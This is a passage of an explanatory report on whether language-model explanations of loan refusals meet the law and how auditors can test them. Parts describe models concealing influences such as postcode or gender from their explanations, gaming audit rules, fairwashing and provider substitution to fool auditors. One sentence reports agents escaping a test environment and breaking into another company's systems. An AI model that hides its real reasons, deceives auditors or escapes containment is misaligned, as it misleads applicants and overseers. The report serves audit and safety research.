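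The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is the clearest requirement in these rules that an explanation be faithful. A creditor that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Creditors must disclose the real reason even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

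However, the creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also does not have to give a particular number of reasons, and according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. A bare list of factors would probably not be enough under the GDPR.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the factors where she fell furthest short. The following scorecard is invented and has a pass mark of 75.

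| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Time in present job | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Postcode | 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 19 | None |
| Total | 51 | 78 | |

The creditor would give the postcode first, then time in the present job, and perhaps income third. The calculation is useful because an employee looking for the most natural reason would probably have started with income. The commentary also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, or any other method that produces substantially similar results.

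A language model assigns no points, so a bank that uses one cannot fill in this table. The closest substitute is to replace one fact in the file at a time with a value typical of people who were only just approved, run each version many times and record how much the approval rate rises. Facts that support each other would still be a problem, as they are in the removal test. It is unclear whether the CFPB or a court would accept this procedure as substantially similar, but it at least measures the behaviour of the system that made the decision.

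The commentary has separate rules for "judgmental" systems, in which a person assesses the file. There, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed. This standard is looser than the one for scorecards, since an officer reviews many facts that do not affect her decision. A lender might therefore want to class its language model as judgmental and argue that "income" is an acceptable reason because the model did read the income. That argument is weak because the rule still requires the principal reasons, and income was not one. But the commentary was written with scorecards and loan officers in mind, not language models.

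The CFPB has withdrawn two circulars on this problem. In the first, from 2022, it told creditors that they must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use complex algorithms to make decisions, and that not understanding their own technology was no defence. In the second, from 2023, it warned them against ticking a reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list dates both withdrawals to 12 May 2025, when the Bureau withdrew 67 documents.

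The withdrawal changed less than it might seem. According to the National Consumer Law Center's description of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the Bureau did not dispute any of the documents' conclusions. Its stated reason was a general policy against issuing guidance. In *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the trade body America's Credit Unions quotes the notice's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the documents in consumer cases.

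Regulation B and its commentary, which require creditors to give the factors actually considered, are still in force. The warning about sample forms also remains in an appendix to the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, checked for updates in August 2026, a creditor who ticks reasons on a form does not meet the notice requirement if those reasons are "not the factors actually used". But applicants have lost a federal agency's public position on how this applies to complex algorithms, and the agency is probably less willing to pursue lenders who get it wrong.

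If the invented bank were American, its letter citing "income too low" would break the law. A letter citing "place of residence" would comply, because the bank does not have to explain why the postcode mattered. It would also let the applicant challenge the use of her address, which the letter about income does not.

### Can the bank simply send the model's own explanation?

It would be cheap for the bank to ask the model why it refused each loan and paste the answer into the letter. The argument that this cannot discharge the bank's duty runs as follows:

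1. Regulation B, and the GDPR as the CJEU interprets it, require an account of what actually entered into the decision.
2. A letter that gives a false account does not meet this requirement, however convincing it is.
3. A self-explanation sometimes omits or misstates what moved the model's answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text when this has happened.
4. A bank that sends self-explanations unchecked has no other evidence of what moved the answers.
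5. So the bank cannot know whether any particular letter meets its duty, and over many letters it will send some that don't.

The bank cannot reject the first premise by reading "procedure and principles" as a description of the system in general. On that reading, it could write to every applicant that a language model had compared her file with the bank's lending rules. But the CJEU included the result of the decision in the right to an explanation and required Dun & Bradstreet to account for CK's own assessment.

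The third premise rests on experiments that used hints, exam questions and invented résumés, so the bank could object that its own model might do better on its own files. That is possible, but the bank would have to test the model to find out, and would then no longer be relying on the self-explanation alone.

A more serious difficulty is that some self-explanations are true. If the model refuses someone because her repayments are too high and writes exactly that, the letter is accurate, and Regulation B requires accuracy but not proof that the creditor checked. The argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion in step 5, not the claim that a self-explanation can never satisfy the law. The bank's position is worse under the GDPR, because controllers must also be able to demonstrate that they comply with the regulation's principles, including transparency. A bank whose only evidence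 is the model's own explanation would struggle to do that for any letter, even an accurate one.

The bank also cannot easily shift the blame to the software. The commentary on Regulation B protects a creditor when a third party makes a mistake in notifying applicants on its behalf, but only if the creditor gave the third party accurate information for the notice and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent violations. To qualify, the creditor must know its reasons before anyone writes the letter.

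The best argument for the bank is that the duty to explain the refusal is the bank's, so it may give its own reasons. If a loan officer reads the file, applies the rule and refuses the loan, her reasons are the reasons for the decision. A letter stating them would be accurate even if the model's explanation of itself were wholly unfaithful.

This is right whenever the officer makes the decision herself. Regulation B then requires the bank to give the factors she reviewed, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and Article 86 of the AI Act adds only that the bank must describe the model's role. The bank's rule would give her a reason to refuse the loan with repayments of €800, but it would have led her to approve the €500 loan. If she refuses that loan because the model did, she has no reasons of her own to give, and whatever she writes justifies a decision that somebody else's software made.

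Regulation B's commentary has a rule for mixed cases that helps to separate the two situations. It was written for lenders who combine a score with an officer's assessment:

- If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score.
- If she passes it and the officer then refuses her, they must come from the officer's assessment, even if the score used the same factors.
- If the score neither passes nor fails her and the officer then refuses, they must come from both.

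This means that a bank whose language model rejects files before anyone sees them can't have an officer compose reasons afterwards. A model that only recommends looks more like the last case, so the letter should probably include what drove the recommendation as well as what persuaded the officer. The bank then needs to know what drove the recommendation, and it can't learn that from the officer's reasons.

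The bank can also test the model's reasons before giving them as its own. It treats the explanation as a guess and changes the fact the model named, as the employee did with the postcode. If the answer changes over several runs, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that changing this fact changed the answer. Skipping the test would be risky even when the model provides its own counterfactual, since those often fail when tried.

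A test of one fact may still miss another, and the rules differ on how much that matters. If either a higher income or another postcode would have led to approval, a national court could perhaps accept a statement about income alone under the GDPR. Regulation B would require the bank to mention the postcode too if it was a principal reason. To find factors missing from the model's explanation, the bank has to vary facts it has no reason to suspect, including sensitive ones. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act let deployers do more of this testing. They extend to deployers a legal basis for processing special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary, and subject to safeguards.

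The table shows how the three rules would apply to letters that the bank might send about the €500 loan. The GDPR and Regulation B entries are for a decision the model made alone. The Article 86 entries are for a decision in which an officer followed the model's recommendation, assuming that the article already applies. The entries marked "probably" are judgements about how a court would read the text.

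| What the letter tells the applicant | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You did not meet our lending criteria | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Your income is too low | Not enough | Probably not enough | Not enough |
| Place of residence | Probably not enough | Not enough without the model's role | Enough |
| We would have approved the loan with a different postcode | Probably enough | Not enough without the model's role | Enough |
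| The model's full technical documentation | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

The second row is the letter the model would have written by itself. The letter about the different postcode is the best of the five, but a bank that had done the work to write it would be unlikely to send it, because the bank's own rule would require it to approve the loan once the employee's runs had shown that only the postcode was preventing approval.

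## What an auditor can learn from a self-explanation

An auditor who comes to the bank a year later will find thousands of refusal letters, each with a reason, and probably no record of anyone testing the model with a different postcode. She can use the letters as a list of claims to check, but reading them won't show her how the model behaves.

### From testimony to evidence

What a model writes about its own reasons is testimony. Evidence is a claim that the auditor has checked against the model's behaviour. She can turn testimony into evidence in four steps, shown here for the refusal of the €500 loan:

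1. Take the factor that the explanation names, which is the applicant's income.
2. Derive a prediction. If income decided the case, the model should approve the same file at some higher income, and should go on refusing it if only the postcode changes.
3. Change the file accordingly and run each version many times.
4. Compare the answers with the prediction.

The model refuses the application at every income the auditor tries and approves it with the other postcode, so both predictions fail. She can now report that changing the postcode turned twenty refusals into twenty approvals, but only for this file, this version of the model and this prompt. That finding would hold even if nobody had asked the model for an explanation. If the bank updates the model, she will have to run the files again.

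How much she can check depends on how definite the explanation is.

| What the model writes | What should happen if it is true | What the auditor does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Your income is too low | The model approves the loan at some higher income | Raises the income in steps |
| Our rule does not allow repayments above a third of income | The answer follows the rule when the rule changes | Puts a different limit in the prompt |
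| The postcode played no part | The approval rate is the same with other postcodes | Swaps postcodes |
| The two applicants were equal, so the choice was random | Each applicant wins about half the time | Runs the same pair many times |
| We considered your circumstances as a whole | Nothing in particular | Has nothing to test |

An explanation that cites a rule may sound especially solid, so it should be tested separately. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then deleted, swapped or negated the governing rule while leaving the case unchanged. The verdicts often stayed the same. The general-purpose models were right on 90% to 92% of cases, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the result largely to easy cases, which a model can decide without reading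 the rule. A model that cites the bank's one-third rule could likewise be relying on general knowledge about lending, in which case it would make the same decisions after the bank lowered the limit to a quarter.

A claim of randomness can only be tested over many runs. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes models that had to choose between activities at random but favoured one of them. The share of biased choices is

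biased share = 2 × (share of runs in which the model picks its favourite − 0.5)

If a model picks its favourite of two options in 80% of runs, 60% of its choices are biased and the other 40% split evenly between the two. The models' explanations rarely mentioned this bias. They usually described the choice as random, or as close to random as a language model could manage. A single choice would not have revealed the bias.

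An auditor with limited time will be tempted to test only the factors that the explanations name. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why this is a mistake. In their set-up, a model gives each factor in a case a score from 0 to 1 for its influence. The auditor replaces the factor several times, counts how often the answer changes, and penalises the model by the squared difference between its score and her estimate. On average the penalty is

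penalty = (score − true influence)² + true influence × (1 − true influence) / number of replacements

Suppose that replacing the postcode changes the answer 80% of the time, and that the auditor makes three replacements. An accurate score of 0.8 incurs an average penalty of about 0.05, because three tries give only a rough estimate. A score of 0 incurs about 0.69 if she checks the postcode. But if she allots her checks in proportion to the scores, she never checks a factor with a score of 0, so the model incurs no penalty for leaving the postcode out. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports would instead encourage it to name factors that made no difference. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give every factor some chance of being checked, whatever the model reports.

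Five commercial language models were told the payoffs for suppressing factors and for reporting them accurately, and they almost always switched between the two as the audit rule changed. A model that writes refusal letters isn't normally scored on them, so the experiment doesn't show that models hide factors from auditors in ordinary use. The incentive would matter if a developer trained a model on its audit results, or if the bank's staff could choose which letters to send.

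### A thousand explained decisions

Suppose the bank's model has made and explained 1,000 decisions. For each one, the auditor changes the file slightly and predicts the model's new answer. She would predict about 720 answers correctly without the explanations and about 820 with them. These totals are invented, but they are close to what Mayne and colleagues measured for the better models. The explanations prevent 100 mistakes, so they are clearly worth having.

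In the example, about 7% of the 1,000 explanations are highly misleading, which is roughly the rate that Mayne and colleagues found for leading models. They counted pairs of cases, so the example allows one changed file for each decision. These 70 or so explanations would lead any reader to the wrong prediction about the changed file. Nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest, because the same model wrote all 1,000 in the same vocabulary.

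The auditor can find the 70 only by running the changed files. If she tests a random sample, and the test always exposes a misleading explanation, she can expect these results:

| Decisions tested | Misleading explanations found | Misleading explanations left among the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 70 |
| 50 | 3 or 4 | 66 or 67 |
| 300 | 21 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 0 |

An auditor who checks a sample of 50 explanations has about a 98% chance of finding at least one that is misleading. With a sample of 300, she can also estimate the share that are misleading, at somewhere between 5% and 9%. But 49 applicants in the untested part would still have misleading letters, and she couldn't tell which applicants they were.

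Testing all 1,000 files takes 40,000 runs, 20 for each original and 20 for each changed version, which a program can do unattended. The harder problem is that an explanation can pass a test of one change and fail a test of another. "Income too low" would pass a test that altered only the length of the loan. If each file holds ten facts and the auditor changes them one at a time, she needs 220,000 runs, and she will still miss the effect of facts that matter only in combination.

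The auditor might do better by choosing which decisions to test. In initial experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped the predictors more when the model stated higher confidence in its answer. She could therefore test more of the low-confidence decisions, though she would still need to test some of the others, because many confident answers would still have misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The bank could truthfully tell a regulator that its explanations make the model more predictable, but this would not help the 70 applicants.

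### When the company chooses what the auditor sees

All of this assumes that the auditor sees the system as it is. But the company under audit usually controls the prompt, the model and the choice of explanation, and it can use each of them to look better than it is.

The prompt can change the reasons a model gives without changing its decisions. If the bank instructs its model to explain refusals in financial terms, every letter will mention income or debts, even if the bank meant only to keep the letters professional.

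The auditor may also get a different model from the one customers get. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) deals with providers who advertise a large model and quietly run a smaller, cheaper one. It describes this as hard to detect from outside because a dishonest provider could recognise test questions or mix answers from both models. Special hardware that certifies which program is running could help, but the provider would have to install it.

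Finally, the company can choose which explanation to send. Suppose the model mentions the postcode in nine explanations out of ten. If an employee generates ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one omits the postcode, and she can send that one. Counterfactuals can be picked in the same way. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that one decision often has several valid counterfactuals, which lets a provider return the convenient one. The lender who mentions income and withholds sex is doing this, and a test of the counterfactual in the letter would confirm that it is valid.

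Fairwashing means presenting a biased system through explanations that make it look fair. The term comes from *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which was written before companies used language models for such decisions. The paper imagines a company that fears an audit of its opaque model. The company looks for a short list of if-then rules that mostly gives the same answers as the model but treats groups more equally, then shows the auditor this list as an explanation of the model.

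To show that this was possible, they built a program, LaundryML, that generates many such lists and prefers those with the lowest value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × length of the list

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share that gets the favourable prediction. A larger β makes the program give more weight to looking fair, and λ keeps the list short enough to read. They tested it on two conventional classifiers, one that predicted high incomes from American census data and one that predicted reoffending in Florida.

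| Prediction | Real model's gap between groups | Gap in the chosen rule list | Cases on which the list agrees with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, white and Black people | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

Sex was the second most influential feature in the income model but came last in the rule list. An auditor who compared the reoffending list with the real model's decisions would notice that they differ in a quarter of cases, but might accept the income list, which agrees with its model in nine-tenths of cases, as a reasonable simplification.

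The task was easier still when a single person complained, because the rule list then had to match the model only on that person's case. With the highest β, the program found a list for each of 2,634 rejected women that gave the same rejection and showed no unfairness among similar people. This gives auditors a good reason to distrust explanations they receive one at a time.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations also fit new cases and other models they were not built for, and they expect detection to be difficult. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model.

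The published demonstrations mostly concern conventional classifiers. In the closest test with a language model, Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method of searching for unmentioned influences. They gave Gemma 3 27B standing instructions to favour applicants with a certain characteristic and to keep this out of its reasoning. The search caught 34 of 40 such cases. It missed the other six because the program that checks for mentions wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. So a company could hide a preference this way, but an auditor who can submit files of her own has a good chance of finding it.

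A bank that uses a language model, though, doesn't need to search for a fair-looking explanation. The model can refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then write a letter giving income as the reason, which the bank can forward in good faith. Aïvodji and colleagues considered a dishonest company, but the applicant is misled just as much when the bank is honest.

### What each level of access adds

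*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should have at least black-box access, because its results are bound to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true if she is querying the system that customers use, which she can make more likely by sending invented applications unannounced through the bank's ordinary loan form. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for also giving auditors access to the model's internals (often called white-box access) and to records of how the company built and uses it.

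| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Whether changing a fact changes the answer, and whether groups get different results | Whether customers get the same model |
| Black-box with reasoning traces | Whether the trace mentions a factor that she has shown to matter, and whether the letter dropped it | Whether the trace records everything that moved the answer |
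| Internal | Whether the model's internal representation of, say, gender can shift its decisions | Whether it does so on real files |
| Company records | Which model, prompt and file produced a particular letter | How the model would treat a file nobody has submitted |

Reasoning traces are most useful as a source of leads. If the trace for the €500 loan contains a remark about the applicant's neighbourhood, the auditor knows what to change first. She learns very little from a trace without such a remark. A reasoning summary is a poorer source of leads because it may omit the remark.

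In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each of these resources helps in three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model it could see.

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a classifier's average prediction. More queries and a larger auditing network reduced the error by up to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the classifier's answers, which the auditor already has.

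In the task most like a dishonest audit, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries she made. When she could also see the model's raw score and all its internal layers, the average AUC rose to about 0.69, which is still poor. The audited models were small classifiers with five input values, so these figures may not apply to language models.

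The last task did use language models, four of them, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditing network had to tell lies from honest replies, where a lie was a wrong answer that the model gave when instructed to deceive, on a question it otherwise got right. Trained on the text and word probabilities of 3,000 replies, the network reached an AUC of 0.90. With 100 replies and access to one internal layer, it reached 0.92, and with 3,000 replies and that layer, 0.98. But even with the most data and full access, its average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that it hadn't trained on. On some of these, more access made the results worse.

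Even a perfect lie detector would not settle whether a self-explanation is faithful. The lies that Goyal and colleagues studied contradict something the model answers correctly elsewhere. An explanation such as "income too low" may contradict nothing, because the model may have no accurate account of its own decision.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender, using texts in which gender is more or less prominent. They then take a loan file with every explicit sign of gender removed, shift the model's internal representation of it towards "female" or "male" by varying amounts, and record how the prediction changes. In simulated trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis, the predictions depended substantially on protected characteristics,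 even where changing words in the file had suggested little or no dependence.

The difference matters because a model can infer gender from details that a tester leaves unchanged, such as hobbies. But changing the model's internal representation of gender shows what it would do if it took the applicant to be more female, and real files may never shift the representation that far. Cyberey and colleagues partly address this with a different way of changing the text, which also found bias that their first text-based test had missed. An auditor would be wise to do the same, first using internal access to find a possible bias and then checking whether it appears with files that an applicant could have sent.

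Explanations and audits of all kinds become less reliable under adversarial testing, when somebody is deliberately trying to mislead the model or the auditor.

### Searching for influences that nobody mentioned

In every test so far, someone had to suspect a factor before checking it. The study by Arcuschin and colleagues that found Claude Sonnet 4's unmentioned preference on religion automates the suspicion as well. It needs only black-box access and the model's written reasoning, and it works as follows:

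1. A program sorts the files into ten groups of similar cases and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might matter.
2. For each factor, the language model writes instructions for adding it to a file and for removing it. Another model judges whether the edits would change anything else. This check threw out 42% of the suggestions.
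3. The program drops factors that the tested model openly cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
4. The tested model decides both versions of 200 files, then of twice as many, and so on. The program counts the files on which the decision flips, and again drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of those flips.
5. Testing stops early when the result is already clear or when the factor has almost no chance of reaching significance. This saves about a third of the cost.

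The statistical test looks only at the flips. If a is the number of files approved only with the factor and b the number approved only without it, the test is based on

(a − b)² / (a + b)

Suppose that mentioning fluent English gets 60 applicants approved who would otherwise be refused, and has the opposite effect on 30. The formula gives 900 / 90 = 10, and a result that large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. A program that tests 50 factors will find some apparent influences by luck, so it divides the usual 5% threshold by 50, to 0.1%. This result would usually count as strong evidence, but it doesn't meet that stricter threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they miss some real influences as a result.

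The search covered seven models, with 1,336 files for hiring, 2,500 for loans and 1,500 for university admissions. Five of the models favoured women in hiring without citing gender as a reason. The loan search was repeated five times on Gemma 3 12B to see how much the results depended on chance. All five runs found an effect of gender, four found an effect of English proficiency, and no run contradicted another.

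The step that judges whether the model has mentioned a factor agreed with human annotators on 84% of 100 examples. When it was wrong, it tended to find mentions that the annotators did not. The search is therefore more likely to miss an unmentioned influence than to wrongly report one.

An auditor should probably drop the 30% filter. If a model cites religion in 40% of the decisions that religion changed, the filter discards religion as openly mentioned, even though 60% of those applicants got a letter that left it out. And if she is looking for discrimination, it doesn't matter whether the letters mention religion.

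A gap that is harder for the auditor to close is that the search tests only factors a language model proposes. The model proposed Spanish fluency and a formal tone, which earlier researchers had not tried, but it might never propose anything as odd as the loan's ID number, which influenced models in the test on American loan files. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest adding factors proposed by people who know the field. The auditor could also include every column in the bank's database, even those that seem irrelevant.

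### Explanations as assurance

Companies have reason to offer explanations as proof that a system is under control, because explanations are easy to produce and most laws on automated decisions require them. In a January 2026 opinion piece for Mint, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal claims that most AI laboratories now use AI to write the documents they need to meet such requirements. He gives no examples, but his description of the result as "designed to sound like" an explanation fits many of the letters in the experiments.

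Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it had no viable dedicated test for faithful reasoning. This matters to an auditor because Anthropic has full access to Claude's internals, while a bank that rents the model does not. A bank that presents the model's reasoning as assurance is therefore claiming more than the developer did. Mayne and colleagues have since offered a test, but it covers ordinary cases, and they leave open how it relates to cases where a model has something to gain from misreporting.

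Supervisors have given less guidance than one might expect. The CFPB has withdrawn its warning to lenders about complex algorithms. In the EU, a data protection authority can examine what a company withholds from an applicant as a trade secret, but that power doesn't establish how often an explanation can be wrong and still count as assurance for an auditor. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the AI Act sets no measurable threshold for transparency, and they feared that explanation duties would become a box-ticking exercise.

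Outside examiners may get little access even after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test any explanation it had left of its own reasons by changing an input and seeing whether it behaved differently.

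### Auditing explanations or outcomes

The lawyer in Mint argues that regulators should stop asking AI systems to explain themselves and instead make companies prove performance by outcomes. Each system would have limits it must never cross, continuous monitoring, and people who can step in if it crosses one. In his view, it doesn't matter why a trading program bought a currency as long as it stays within its risk limits. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* makes a similar point about conventional models, arguing that accountability has to rest on how a model affects real people and that a clean-looking explanation chart is no evidence of that.

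For the bank, an outcome audit would compare approval rates by postcode, or swap postcodes in otherwise identical files. It would find the fault in the €500 decision regardless of what the letters said. It would also find the fault if the model truthfully wrote "we refused you because of your postcode", whereas an audit of explanations would pass that letter as accurate.

But the outcome audit would also pass a model that decides every case by the bank's rule and then gives applicants the wrong reasons. GPT-4o mini's letters to the Saudi employees had this problem, since the classifier made the decisions and the errors were all in the letters' explanations of them. An outcome audit would also miss differences in how fully a model explains itself to different groups, which Veldanda argues auditors should measure separately.

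Averages can hide faults in the decisions too. Suppose the model favours city postcodes for tenants and country postcodes for homeowners. Swapping city for country changes 80 decisions, but 40 people are newly approved and 40 newly refused, so the approval rate stays the same and the formula in the automated search gives zero. An explanation might have revealed the postcode's effect if one of the letters to a tenant had mentioned where he lived.

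A gap in outcomes also needs interpretation. If the bank approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, the cause may be a difference in income that the bank's rule is meant to take into account. The auditor can check by changing group membership while keeping income the same, which is also how she would test an explanation. So auditing outcomes and auditing explanations require much the same runs, and they differ mainly in where she gets the factors to change.

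The auditor can also use the runs to find which letters need correcting. Once she knows that postcodes sway the model, she can resubmit every refused file with a range of other postcodes and list the files that the model then approves. An audit of approval rates alone would not identify these applicants, and letters that mention income would not have prompted them to complain.

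## Usefulness, and how it can be improved

The auditor's runs catch misleading letters only after the bank has sent them, so the bank would do better to send helpful explanations in the first place. An explanation is useful if its reader decides or acts better with it than without it. For a loan officer, that means appropriate reliance. For an applicant, it means taking a next step that has some chance of working, such as asking for a smaller loan or lodging a complaint. Liking the explanation, understanding it or feeling surer after reading it isn't enough, because all of these can increase while the reader's decisions stay the same.

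### Reading the reasons as arguments

In their 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations are highly plausible and potentially very useful, though their faithfulness is questionable. They want readers to evaluate a self-explanation as an argument rather than treat it as a report on how the model works. In their medical example, the model gives the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the choice to the doctor. They also suggest having different models argue different sides before a group of people who then decide, but they have not tested any of these ideas.

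The same paper states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and that usefulness depends on faithfulness. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper's position. If self-explanations are as doubtful as it argues, readers could hardly ever use them.

The conflict goes away once we separate claims about the case from claims about how a decision was made. If a model recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidneys are working poorly, it is making a claim about the patient and the drug. The doctor can look up the kidney results and the dosing guidance, and if both support the lower dose she can prescribe it, whatever went on inside the model. "We refused your loan because your income is too low" is a claim about the decision, and the applicant has nothing to check it against. So the warning holds for accounts of a decision, but it is too strong for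 arguments about a patient or a law.

| What the reader wants to do | What the text has to get right | Can she check it herself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a treatment | The patient and the medicine | Usually, if she is a doctor |
| Decide whether the bank's rule allows a loan | The file and the rule | Yes, if she has both |
| Find out what to change before applying again | How the model would treat a changed file | Not without access to the model |
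| Challenge a refusal as discriminatory | What moved the model | Not without access to the model |

A reader who treats the model's explanation as an argument should also limit how much weight they give its answer. The doctor can rely on the kidney results and the guidance, but she shouldn't count the model's agreement as further evidence, because the model may only be repeating a guess she typed into the prompt. Arguments on both sides can help her notice what a single argument leaves out, but they also lead her to reject more correct answers.

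Herrewijnen and colleagues also want self-explanations to help people contest automated decisions. That use is in the bottom half of the table, where faithfulness is essential. They accept that self-explanations are not enough on their own when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human oversight.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train a model to explain its answers more accurately, but they have no ready-made set of correct explanations to train it on. A word that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so developers have to work out the correct explanations from the behaviour of the model they are training.

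Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with a simple form of feature attribution. Given the text "I hate waking up early", the model labels it negative. The researchers then black out one word at a time and calculate

influence of a word = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without the word)

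The word with the highest score, here "hate", becomes the correct explanation. They wrote it in one of three styles: naming the word, repeating the text with the word blacked out, or replacing the word with one that should reverse the label, such as "love". They trained two sizes of Tulu 2, an open model built on Llama 2, on 50,000 of these explanations. They added 10,000 examples from the model's original training so that it would not lose its other skills.

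To test the result, they made the edit each explanation implied and counted how often the label changed. The table gives the share of labels that changed, before and after training, for the larger model (13 billion parameters).

| Task | Naming the word | Blacking it out | Changing a word to reverse the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
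| Relation between two sentences | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| Topic of news headlines | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both model sizes, 15 of the 18 scores rose. Training on correct labels instead of explanations did not have this effect.

The scores after training are still low, partly because many tweets in the test have no single word that decides the label. Even the explanations that the researchers built, which name the most influential word in each tweet, passed only 30.4% of the time. No other choice of word could have done better, because with two possible labels, if blacking out any one word reverses the label, blacking out the most influential word will too. The rise from 14.0% to 25.5% is therefore about 70% of the possible improvement.

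A model trained to name the decisive word in tweets also improved by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on headlines, without training on either, and got better at the other two styles. Training in those styles did not reliably carry over to new tasks.

After the larger model learned to name words, its accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on tweets but fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs and from 81.5% to 59.7% on headlines. These figures don't support Doi and colleagues' claim that the models' accuracy did not change significantly. A bank would be unlikely to accept 22 more wrong decisions in every hundred in return for better explanations.

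Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for output that meets some criterion. One of their examples goes like this:

1. The model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and has to say whether he wanted to help or to take credit. It answers that he wanted to help.
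2. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan now "secretly" stayed late. The model answers that he wanted to take credit.
3. The model explains its second answer.
4. It gets a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly", because the word changed its answer. If the word had changed nothing, it would get the reward for leaving it out.

This is stricter than the hint test, which only covers cases where the hint worked. The score is the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that always or never mentions the word scores 0.

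Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which both scored near 0 beforehand. After training on random inserted words, Llama reached 0.536 and Qwen 0.404. With inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, they reportedly reached 0.664 and 0.607, and up to 0.691 on question sets not used in training. However, the paper gives exactly the same figures for inserted opinions as for a different test, in which models only had to say whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set may be a copying error.

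Ordinary training on labelled examples taught the models to detect, in the yes-or-no test, which insertions had changed their answers. But when they then had to explain an answer, they often wrote that the inserted word had made no difference. A model can therefore have the information and still leave it out of its explanation, so explanations may not become faithful just because models learn more about their own behaviour.

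Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the models' accuracy fell. They also identified the influential insertions before training, so some of the improvement may come from answers that shifted towards the old labels. The trained models wrote shorter explanations, which avoids false mentions but gives a supervisor less information.

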